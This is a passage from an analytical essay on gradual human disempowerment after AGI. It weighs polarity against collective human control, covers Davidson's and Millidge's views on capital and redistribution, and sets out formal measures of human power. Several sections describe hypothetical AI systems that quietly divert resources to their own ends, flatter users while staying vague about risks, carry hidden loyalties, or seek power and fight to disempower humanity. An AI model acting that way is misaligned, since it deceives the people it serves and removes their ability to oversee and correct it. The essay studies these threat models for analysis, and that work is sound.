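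To redistribute income, the state could tax automated firms and send everyone a monthly payment, which would restore much of the spending power that people lost with their wages. But people would then depend on the state for what employers used to provide. The state would become a rentier state in relation to its own citizens, because its revenue would come from the firms and no longer from the people it pays. A reply on Kulveit's behalf, below Davidson's post, compared a worker who loses her savings but can go on earning with a pensioner who may starve if he loses his pension. The payments would keep people comfortable, but people would have to use politics to hold the government to its promise, without being able to withhold anything it needs.

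Davidson suggests a more secure version. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the returns. The income would then continue without a new decision each year, and a government would have to confiscate property to stop it, which is harder than declining to renew a grant. In 2016, Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund by vetoing part of the money. Such a cut would be more difficult if residents personally owned the capital, though courts and police would still have to enforce their rights.

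The links between systems can strengthen human control as well as weaken it. Voters who still have influence can tax AI firms, fund independent media and break up monopolies, and each success makes the next one easier. The argument for decline therefore depends on the claim that the falling need for human work would weaken human control over all three systems. Nobody has measured whether this effect would be stronger than the institutions that resist it.

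*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, another of Sahoo's 2026 papers, describes how resistance might wear out. Governments keep moving money and analysts from preventing slow problems to handling visible crises. Prevention experts leave because crises keep interrupting their work, and rebuilding their departments would mean competing for funds with AI systems that already do the job faster. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as ways to contest AI decisions. Because these estimates come from a model Sahoo built, they have little value as a forecast.

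Invented figures for the League show how this could look to an outside observer. They apply to each of the five states and exclude any redistribution.

| | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of powers | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Largest share of power | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Wages as a share of income | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Income of people at large as a share of the total | 70% | 48% | 29% |
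| Government revenue from taxes on people | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| What it would take to return a ministry to human staff | One year | Ten years and a deep recession | Nobody knows how |

By the last column, the League has become the Hollow League, but its flags, borders and armies are the same. A foreign diplomat would see no change in the balance of power.

The automated firms in this example are not powers themselves, because none can overrule its state. Each state still commands the force on its territory and could close any single company. But it has no reason to act on its citizens' behalf, and they cannot make it do so. If the states could no longer control the firms, the polarity would change as well, but human control would already have fallen by then.

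### Conditions at the beginning

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's systems mostly produce outcomes that satisfy people, which some readers think is too generous. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other researchers dispute the interpretation, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, the League would start lower on the axis than its constitutions suggest. Its citizens would also have more to lose from automation, because more of their influence would come from their work and less from their votes.

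Other critics accept the starting point but would not expect everyone to lose power if three conditions held. AI systems would have to be free of serious deception and sabotage, they could not have strong property rights until people had very good reason to trust them, and the world would have to avoid a war that threatened humanity. Owners, politicians and audiences would then still be human, would know roughly what was going on, and could change course if the results were obviously bad.

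Defenders of the argument answer that an AI system can have a great deal of influence without any rights. It can manage assets for an owner who never looks at them, or act through someone who lends it a bank account. They add that knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee a response. Climate scientists have given governments detailed warnings for more than thirty years, and the response still falls short. The climate example also gives the critics some support, because governments have made some correction, even if it is late and partial.

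Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on AI systems with unwanted goals or end with a few humans in charge. He can imagine all humans losing power even if developers have solved alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems want what their users want. But he guesses this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

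He also tried to build the strongest case against his own view, using a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs, including the United States, China and the European Union. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they are slightly misaligned. To stay competitive, every owner has to use systems that deliver a little value and divert more than 99 per cent of resources to the systems' own ends. Hundreds of executives and officials could object, but they are in no danger of dying, and their ideologies lead them to believe that nothing of value is being lost. The blocs cannot make a deal because none will let another bloc's AI inspect its own closely enough to establish trust.

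Davidson found this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Millions of AI researchers working for years would probably either fix a slight misalignment or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a different kind of threat. The story is useful for the matrix because humans lose nearly everything to systems that never tried to take it, even though all the blocs survive and none conquers another.

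### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

Some critics reply that people could avoid losing control if everyone had an AI adviser that did what they wanted and answered truthfully. Before handing her department over to AI, a minister could ask whether this would eventually leave people powerless, and choose a different plan if the answer was yes. Shareholders and board members could ask the same question about their companies. The critics argue that this wouldn't require unusual foresight or public spirit, because people with power generally want to keep it.

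An AI's advice will only be as far-sighted as the person who receives it. A founder might accept a bargain that makes him rich for a hundred years and then leaves his company to its AI, and a loyal AI adviser would help him carry it out. Developers could build systems that nudge people towards wiser choices, but then the systems would be steering their users. People may also believe a warning but carry on because, if they alone stopped, someone else would take their place. Competition between states can have the same effect.

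People might also be unable to buy honest AI advisers. In Davidson's attempt to defend the argument, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering products that make them look bad, and eventually the companies' staff have nothing better to consult. The systems are accurate about anything users can check but vague about distant risks. Davidson doubts that it would go so far. Training for accuracy on checkable questions may well carry over to other questions, and the companies' employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. The law could still limit what a citizen's adviser does, for instance if the government's overseers did not let it help organise drastic reform.

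Even without these difficulties, the reply would mainly protect people who already have power. A president who learns that a reform would sideline her can veto it, but a former lorry driver who learns that he is losing influence can't do anything about it unless he still has a vote that counts or work that somebody needs. Good advice to the powerful could keep a world out of the right column but leave it in the middle one.

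Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people a chance to study it and respond with the help of better AI, so much of the work can wait. This is reasonable if people notice the problem while they can still act. In the League, the halfway point might be a good time to act, since returning a ministry to human staff would be painful but possible. But people would be richer than ever, and their advisers would have to persuade them to accept a recession to avoid a loss that most had not felt.

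Davidson also warns against treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI system might govern better and carry out their wishes more effectively than they could. He thinks refusing to hand over decisions in that case could be a grave mistake. On this axis, a handover need not count as a loss of control as long as people can take the decisions back. His objection applies most strongly to proposals to keep humans in jobs merely to have humans do them.

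### Does owning the capital preserve influence?

Davidson argues that if wages disappear, the income from the machines will go to the humans who own them. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI run a business without supervision, but no obvious reason to let it keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, their owners could copy them so cheaply that those wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but among humans.

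*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a related argument. If everyone had an equally good AI investment adviser, all existing fortunes would grow at the same rate. Since nobody could get rich by working or by starting a company, the inequality that existed when AGI arrived would become permanent. In the formula for income, $f$ would stay constant. With $f$ at 0.25 and no wages, people at large would receive a quarter of all income indefinitely, and a small group of owners would get the rest.

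The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects even the owners of capital to lose power. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled the political system, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Their capital was land, but the best returns came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers.

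Millidge argues that no investor today can avoid this by buying a small piece of everything. A stock-market index leaves out most start-ups, and a fast-growing company may need so little outside money that its founders keep most of the gains. A reply on Kulveit's behalf below Davidson's post pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant answered that such rules would shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they would favour the few humans with access and would not move wealth from humans to machines.

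Millidge adds that owners would have to capture all the value their capital creates to keep their share. Medieval landlords came close, because they knew what each field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. Investors in a new industry cannot know what it will yield, so some of the gain goes to others. If 1 per cent goes to others in every round of growth, he argues, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically towards zero.

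The size of the leak makes an enormous difference. Suppose owners keep a fraction $c$ of the new wealth that their capital produces, and the newcomers keep the rest along with everything that their own capital earns. Each doubling of total wealth then multiplies the original owners' share by

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

A leak of 1 per cent would hardly matter. It would multiply the owners' share by 0.995 each time the economy doubled, so they would still hold half of everything after 138 doublings, when the economy would be more than $10^{41}$ times its original size. Millidge guesses, however, that established owners capture less than half of new value even today. If they captured exactly half, the factor would be 0.75. After eight doublings they would hold about 10 per cent of an economy 256 times as large, and would be 26 times as rich as at the start. He likewise expects most people to live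 far better than they do now while their share of the economy dwindles.

The leaked wealth would not necessarily go to machines. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy had a legal right to own factories, and AI systems have no such right today. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that own property and act for themselves, because obedient systems are more useful to whoever pays for them. He thinks independent ones are more likely to come from mistakes, malicious people or a gradual increase in autonomy, and he wants governments to prevent populations of them from emerging. If governments succeeded, wealth would mostly leak from some humans to others, as it does now.

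Millidge's remaining argument doesn't require AI systems to own anything. Shareholders know little about the companies they own, especially when they hold small stakes in thousands of them, and managers make nearly all the decisions. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones, so Millidge thinks owners could lose control long before ownership changed hands. Critics point out that companies today generally earn money for their shareholders even when the shareholders have no idea how. That is a good reason to expect owners to stay rich, but it doesn't show that they would decide what the economy does.

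The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the League would end up. If Davidson is right, it moves to the middle column, with a few owners and officials controlling each state. If Millidge is right, it moves further, to the right column, although the political power of humans on Earth may outlast their economic power by some time. Even broad ownership might not keep the League in the left column, because most small shareholders today cannot direct the companies they own.

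## Whether the two axes vary independently

As the League declines into the Hollow League, human control falls while the effective number of powers stays at 4.4. This one case proves that control can change while that number stays the same. It does not show whether rivalry among the five states made the decline more likely, or whether people would have kept more control under a single world government.

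### Logical, causal and statistical independence

The axes are logically independent if a world can be described for every cell of the matrix without contradiction, however unlikely that world is. The six cells pass this test, but the very top of the control axis would not. If people worldwide could make any joint decision binding on every state and every AI system, humanity as a whole could overrule each of them and would be the only power. Several powers can coexist with a great deal of human control, as in the League, but some worldwide matters will then depend on agreements that any one power can refuse.

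The two axes are causally independent in a weak sense if either can change without the other. One example in each direction is enough to show this. In the League's decline, only control changed. The other axis would change alone if the five democracies federated under an elected government that voters controlled as firmly as they had controlled the separate states. A stronger claim is that neither axis ever affects the other. Establishing that would require ruling out every mechanism connecting them, and there are several plausible ones.

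The two axes are statistically independent if the probability of high human control is the same for any number of powers. In symbols, $P(C \mid N) = P(C)$, where $C$ is high control and $N$ is the number of powers. Measuring this would take a large sample of worlds after AGI, and none exist, so for now any answer rests on judgement.

Two axes can be correlated even if neither affects the other, because something else may affect both. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. If the winning company could also overrule every state, the same technology would have reduced both the number of powers and human control. Opposite effects can also cancel out and hide a causal link. If rivalry makes people lose control about as often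 as a lack of rivals does, an observer would find no correlation, even though the number of powers affected human control in every case.

### Pressure from rivals

A power with rivals may fall behind if it keeps people in jobs that machines do better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how states, with no central authority above them, have to see to their own security and so try to preserve their relative power even if they don't want to dominate anyone. AI that automates labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, and its military uses could let one state dominate the others.

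The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and co-authors study what such competition does inside states. Their article "Anarchy as Architect", in International Studies Quarterly (2024), concerns the effect of competitive pressure and technology on states' internal structure. ("Anarchy" here means the absence of a world government.) MacInnes presented related work with Allan Dafoe at a workshop on civilisation after AGI in July 2025. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded the steps of the argument:

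1. A society's institutions affect how well its people live.
2. They also affect how well the society competes with others.
3. Competition therefore selects some institutions over others as time passes.

MacInnes concluded that when competition is strong enough, a seemingly harmless technology can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

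The first two steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends on whether the institutions that compete best also treat people badly, and history has examples on both sides. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from seed by machine and made slavery in the American South far more profitable. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. But the slave states lost a war against a more industrial opponent, so slavery had enriched slaveholders without making their side stronger. Britain, by contrast, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, near the end of a war in which millions of them had fought.

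Rivalry between states rewards whatever makes a state strong. This can give rulers a reason to educate people and listen to them, but only while a state's strength depends on human work.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to an old saying that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. He said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

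Some historical evidence supports this. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among them. It also finds that government policies to promote adoption were related to concerns about rising international competition. These findings link the number of powers to the speed of adoption, but not to a loss of control by citizens. Mass schooling and the vote spread to much of the world over the same two centuries.

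Competition may also matter only under certain conditions. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* combines a bargaining model with case studies of the Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in South Asia. In the model, international competition shapes state systems only when interaction capacity is already high, which roughly means that states can easily reach and deal with one another. Powers that share the Earth after AGI would be in constant contact, so this limit on competition would do little to protect their citizens from its effects, though it might protect colonies around distant stars.

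At the same workshop, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. One hopeful answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever ruthless agents do and use what they gain for better ends. This resembles Christiano's argument about loyal firms. Schaeffer noted many reasons why the assumption might not hold, including that an agent whose values rule out certain actions can't copy a rival that takes them.

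This drawback is a particular problem for collective control. Suppose a rival's automated army reacts within seconds, and a democracy wants elected officials to review what its own army does. The democracy can match the rival's speed only by giving up the review. By copying the rival, it might therefore preserve its citizens' wealth and safety but take away their say.

### Two rivals or many

Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, spoke immediately after MacInnes. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls his talk a direct rebuttal. Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the players who use them do well. He argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing course alone) that maintains citizens' welfare.

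An invented example, much simpler than an evolutionary model and not taken from Patell, shows one way in which the number of rivals could matter. Each year, $n$ states compete for resources worth 1 in total, and each state either keeps its citizens' protections or cuts them. If they all do the same, they share the resources equally. If one state cuts while the others don't, it takes everything that year, and from the next year on all of them cut. Each government values keeping the protections at $w$ a year, and values next year's gains at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's. Keeping the protections is then worthwhile as long as

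$$w \ge (1 - \delta)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With $\delta$ at 0.8, $w$ has to be at least 0.10 when there are two states, 0.13 when there are three and 0.18 when there are ten. A government that values the protections at 0.12 would keep them if it had one rival and cut them if it had two. A state that already receives half of the resources has less to gain from taking the rest than one that receives a tenth.

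The example assumes that one year's advantage is not decisive. If the first state to cut could hold all the resources forever, $w$ would have to be at least 0.5 even with only two states, and a fast-improving AI system might give a state that kind of lead. The example also assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing and that somebody makes the government value its citizens' protections. Voters can do that, but a dictator might set $w$ at zero, and then the citizens lose their protections whether there are two states or ten. How much control people have at the beginning therefore affects what rivalry does to them.

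Patell's claim is also about welfare, and citizens may be well looked after without having any say. Even so, the claim weakens the assumption that any rivalry must take control away from people.

Other models of two rival states suggest that the pressure depends on weapons as well as the number of powers. In the political scientist James Fearon's model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", since a state that disarmed too far would invite an attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a similar model to examine what happens as attacking gets easier. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. Their welfare falls as the advantage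 shifts towards attack, and later partly recovers. Two worlds with two powers each could therefore differ greatly in how much they have left for anything besides the arms race.

### What a single power removes

A single power has no rival that could overtake it, so it can keep human judges and officials even if they are slow. It can also delay automating a ministry until people understand the system that would run it.

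The same lack of rivals removes outside checks. In 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad during its contest with the Soviet Union. A government with no foreign rival and no foreign allies to win over would not have had that reason.

People under a single power also lose the option of leaving. *Anarchist Automation* (2026), which proposes a decentralised political order for an automated economy, draws on a 1961 analysis of American metropolitan areas by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. They showed that many independent local governments can coordinate public services without one authority over them all. This works partly because residents can move, so a town with bad schools may lose families to a neighbouring town. But towns want those families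 partly for the taxes they pay, and that motive would weaken if machines produced nearly all the revenue.

Moving from several powers to one can help or harm people, depending on how well they control the remaining power. If voters can reliably dismiss a world government, having no rivals gives them more time to make decisions, and they seldom need somewhere to flee. If a dictator rules, people lose the help that rival powers could have given them when they need it most.

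### When people choose the number of powers

Human control can also affect polarity, because people who can act together may decide to merge powers or to keep them apart. Norwegians voted against joining the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994, and British voters chose to leave the Union in 2016, while voters in several other countries approved membership.

They can also merge some functions and leave the rest separate. *Anarchist Automation* traces this idea to Johannes Althusius, an early modern political thinker who described society as nested associations, in which families, guilds, cities and provinces pass upwards only what they cannot handle themselves. The League's voters might create a joint body to control the most dangerous AI systems and leave everything else to the individual members. The world would still have five powers if the members could recall what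 they had delegated, but only one if the joint body could refuse to give it back.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that states will inevitably merge into a world state, which he defined as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, individuals and groups struggle for recognition, while rivalry among states makes war more and more destructive. He thought the growing danger would channel that struggle towards a common authority through five stages, each a response to the instability of the one before. If he is right, what people want affects how many powers there are, even if nobody ever votes on it. If AI systems run the world, however, they might not care about recognition, and Wendt's mechanism would lose one of its two driving forces.

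Greater human control makes the row of the matrix partly a matter of choice, so it doesn't clearly make one row more likely than another. The people choosing would have to consider which row is safer.

### Few superintelligences or many

The security case for few superintelligences begins with weapons. A superintelligence might be able to design cheap ones, such as engineered germs, that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Suppose each holder of such a system has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster on that scale. With nine holders, which is the number of states that have nuclear weapons today, the yearly risk is about 0.9 per cent. With a thousand holders it is

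$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 per cent. People who make this case doubt that other precautions would be enough. Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could invent, and controls on materials might mean watching every laboratory on Earth. Once copies of a system are in general circulation, nobody can recall them. One power, or a small number of powers, would therefore have to stop everyone else from obtaining the most capable systems.

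In principle, a single power that disables unauthorised AI systems is compatible with broad human control. A legislature could vote on the priorities of the permitted systems, or the systems could consult digital proxies for the voters. The best objection is that an authority able to find and disable every unauthorised system could also defeat attempts to hold it to account. Voters would need firm control of it before enforcement began, yet a coup is most likely early in such a project. The security case doesn't require a single power, since two states that monitored each other might enforce the same restrictions.

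The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. They assume that the systems seek power and will shape the future more or less alone. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler, but if there are very many systems, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

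Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise the main danger, which is that the systems might fight long, futile wars with humanity as a civilian casualty. If such wars were likely enough, people would be safer gambling on one system.

Another weakness of the argument is that it depends on how many friendly systems it takes to protect humanity. Imagine 100 systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being friendly. If five friendly ones are enough, humanity is safe with a probability of about 98 per cent. If it takes twenty, the probability is about 0.2 per cent, far below the 10 per cent chance with a single system. The chances may also not be independent, because developers who train their systems by the same methods could all make the same mistake. In that case, 100 systems might be little safer than one.

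Even if many superintelligences would be safer, that wouldn't give people more control, since the friendly systems might still make every important decision for them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model which outcome will occur. Let $A$ be the time the first power-seeking system needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, $D$ the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and $L$ the rival's delay in getting started. One power results if

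$$A < L + D$$

In the model, both systems take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time does not affect the result. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, the speed of that transition is central.

The chance of a single power varies enormously with the estimates. In one of their illustrations, the delay lasts months while attack and defence take days, and the chance is at least 92 per cent. In another, the delay averages 15 units of time, attack 30 and defence 3, and the chance is about 0.3 per cent. They argue provisionally that attack will be quick. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, at least until the defender invests enough to find most flaws.

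None of the three quantities measures human control. But people who can act together could change all of them, for instance by paying for better defences or making the leading developers share their research.

### A correlation that leaves much unknown

Given all these links, it would be a coincidence if the two axes were fully statistically independent, but both can be useful even if they are correlated. The probabilities below are invented, and they combine the matrix's two low-control columns.

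| | High human control | Low human control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Several powers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The probability of low control is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if there is one power and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 if there are several. These would both be 0.70 if the axes were independent, so the axes are correlated. But knowing only that there are several powers still leaves about a one-in-three chance that people are in control.

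Conditional entropy, the measure of remaining uncertainty introduced earlier, quantifies this. Before the observer knows the number of powers, the uncertainty about human control is about 0.881 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning the number lowers the uncertainty to about 0.875 bits, a reduction of less than 1 per cent.

The second axis would still add a lot of information if the correlation were much stronger. If low control had a probability of 0.95 under one power and about 0.53 under several, with the same totals in the bottom row of the table, knowing the number of powers would still leave about 0.71 bits of uncertainty about control, or four-fifths of the original.

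The control axis could also become useless even if it doesn't correlate with the number of powers. A pessimist who was certain that people would lose control under any number of powers would have no uncertainty left to resolve. Anyone who accepts Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumption that superintelligences will shape the future more or less exclusively is close to that position. For them, the axis is mainly a way to describe what people lost and how they might have kept it.

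### Which cells would last

A cell is stable if a world that enters it tends to stay there. Nobody has a convincing account of which cells are stable. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the computer scientist who organised the July 2025 workshop said he had yet to hear an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced a workshop for May 2026, the organisers were still asking what equilibrium politics might reach once humans are no longer necessary.

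The composite scheme's assessment is correspondingly tentative.

| Cell | What could push the world out of it | What could keep it there |
|---|---|---|
| One power, broad human control | Officials or AI systems capture the authority | Separate institutions share the means of force, and voters understand the AI systems |
| One power, control by a few | The rulers fall out, or their AI systems stop obeying | The AI systems stay loyal even after the rulers die |
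| One power, no effective human control | The ruling system breaks down or its goals change | The system can repair itself and preserve its goals |
| Several powers, broad human control | Rivals gain by dropping human decisions, or one state pulls far ahead | Defence is easy, and the powers can inspect one another's AI |
| Several powers, control by a few | One ruler conquers the rest, or all of them hand decisions to AI to keep up | Defence is easy, and no ruler depends on AI advice that nobody can check |
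| Several powers, no effective human control | One system defeats or absorbs the others | Defence is easy, and no system gets far ahead |

Worlds with one power are easier to get stuck in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could make it possible to build extremely stable institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values. One reason is that information about what the founders wanted would no longer have to be lost over time. If technology could preserve entire human minds, later generations could ask the founders what they thought about a new decision.

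A democratic world government could use the same methods to protect itself from capture. To keep its voters in control, it would have to protect the procedure for changing policies but not the policies themselves.

Without such protection, even a small risk of capture adds up. If the Republic, the elected world government, has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of falling to a dictator and cannot recover, its chance of surviving is about 61 per cent over one century and 8 per cent over five. Suppose each state in the League runs the same risk, but its neighbours give a fallen democracy a 2 per cent chance per year of recovering. Each state would then be democratic about 80 per cent of the time in the long run. These figures are invented, and the League calculation depends on the states failing separately. If all five bought their AI systems from one supplier with a hidden loyalty, they might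 fall together, leaving no free neighbour to help.

The League faces dangers that the Republic doesn't. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) models states as a network of allies and enemies. In the model, two great powers of roughly equal strength, counting their allies, both do better by cooperating. If one is slightly stronger, it can gain power by starting a fight, and the model assumes that a fight occurs whenever one side wants it. AI could make equality hard to maintain, since a research lead of a few months might become a large difference in strength. Rivalry could also weaken human control inside each state long before any war.

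Which of the two democratic worlds would last longer therefore depends heavily on technology. If defence is easy and states can verify what their rivals' AI systems do, the League might outlast the Republic, because a state that lost its democracy would still have free neighbours who could help it. If attack is easy and a short lead is decisive, the League would probably not last long enough for that help to matter. The Republic could then last longer, as long as its voters kept control of it.

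## Formal measures of collective human power

Placements on the control axis have so far rested on judgement. If two analysts disagreed about where the League belongs, neither could show that the other was wrong. A formula would at least require them to state what they are counting. The candidate formulas come mostly from robotics, AI safety and the study of voting. They were designed for a single robot, user or assembly, so they need some adapting before they fit a whole population.

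### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted one quantity that could guide any organism without a separate goal for each situation. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Empowerment measures such options as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

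Here $A$ is the action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the actions. The inputs are the possible actions, the possible later states, and the probability that each action leads to each state.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that, when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a country votes on four energy policies. If each outcome of the vote leads to a different policy, the voters together have $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If an AI-run ministry carries out the same policy however they vote, they have $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, even though the ballot offers the same four choices. An unreliable ministry gives a value in between. For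 example, with two options and a ministry that carries out the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, the voters have about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Klyubin and colleagues count only results that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might see that someone can make a particular neuron fire, but the person has no empowerment over that neuron if they never notice any effect. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure both of control and of the ability to sense it. A population's empowerment therefore depends partly on honest statistics, because voters who changed a policy but could never find out what had happened would score zero.

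Calculating the maximum is slow even for one machine. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to run while it is working, and proposes a faster approximation. Nobody could list all the states of a society, so an analyst would have to choose a few decisions and a few results to represent the rest.

### Control over things nobody wants

People can have a lot of influence over results they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot can arrange the surroundings in two ways.

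In one arrangement, the person gets a board of seven switches that help with none of the goals. At each of three steps they can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so they have eight options per step, and their empowerment is $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits. In the other, the switches do nothing, but the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible courses of events and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches. By the same reasoning, an automated economy that offered people a million virtual worlds could raise their measured empowerment while leaving them unable to change any law.

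Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study another quantity, goal revelation, which avoids this mistake. It is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It is zero with the switchboard and 2 bits in the helpful arrangement, the maximum for four equally likely goals.

Revelation has its own fault, because it can be high even when the person never gets what they want. For example, a device that serves two goals might deliver what the person wants nine times in ten and otherwise fail in the same way for both, which gives a revelation of 0.9 bits. If someone rewires it so that each goal produces the other's result, the observer can still work out the goal and revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A person who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite, but the calculation holds their behaviour fixed.

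These examples are extreme by design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 57.8 per cent of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. The disagreements were mostly small, since the state with the most goal revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But every outcome counted as a possible goal in these simulations, so useless control could not occur.

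They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an analyst could estimate from records. It compares $p$, how often people get what they pursue, with $q$, how often they would get it by chance:

$$d(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose a government puts many questions to its voters, each with four options, and one option takes effect each time. Then $q$ is 0.25. If the voters' choice takes effect 90 per cent of the time, the limit is about 1.37 bits. If it takes effect 25 per cent of the time, the limit is zero, however high the turnout. If it never takes effect, the limit is about 0.42 bits, because the vote still determines which option is ruled out. Anyone who uses this formula should therefore report $p$ next to the result.

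### Power as the range of goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build goals into the measure from the start. They want an AI system to use it as its objective, in place of guesses about what people currently want. For every goal $g$ on a broad list, the system estimates the probability $V_h(g)$ that person $h$ would reach it if they pursued it, given their limited rationality and what other people are likely to do. The person's power is

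$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2$$

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits, because they can reach each outcome with a probability of only one half. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that can be reached reliably. Other exponents above 1 would also do this, but to a different degree.

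The next step combines people:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

The parameter $\xi$ determines how much inequality matters, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1. An exponent $\eta$ slightly above 1 discourages large swings in power from one period to the next. Long-term power is the expected sum of $U$ over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

The sum inside the brackets measures disempowerment, so a lower figure is better. If ten people have 1 bit each, the sum is $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. If one of them has 10 bits and the other nine have none, total power is still 10 bits, but the sum rises to about 9. However many more bits that person gains, the sum cannot fall below 9 while the other nine have none.

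Heitzig and Potham designed the formula so that no gain in one other person's power can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. Losing that choice adds 0.5 to the sum, and extra power for another person who already has at least 1 bit can never subtract more than 0.5. However, gains to two other people can outweigh the loss. Raising both from 1 bit to 3 subtracts 0.75, so the trade would count as an improvement under the formula.

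The follow-up paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gives the general rule. Gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each cannot compensate for the loss as long as

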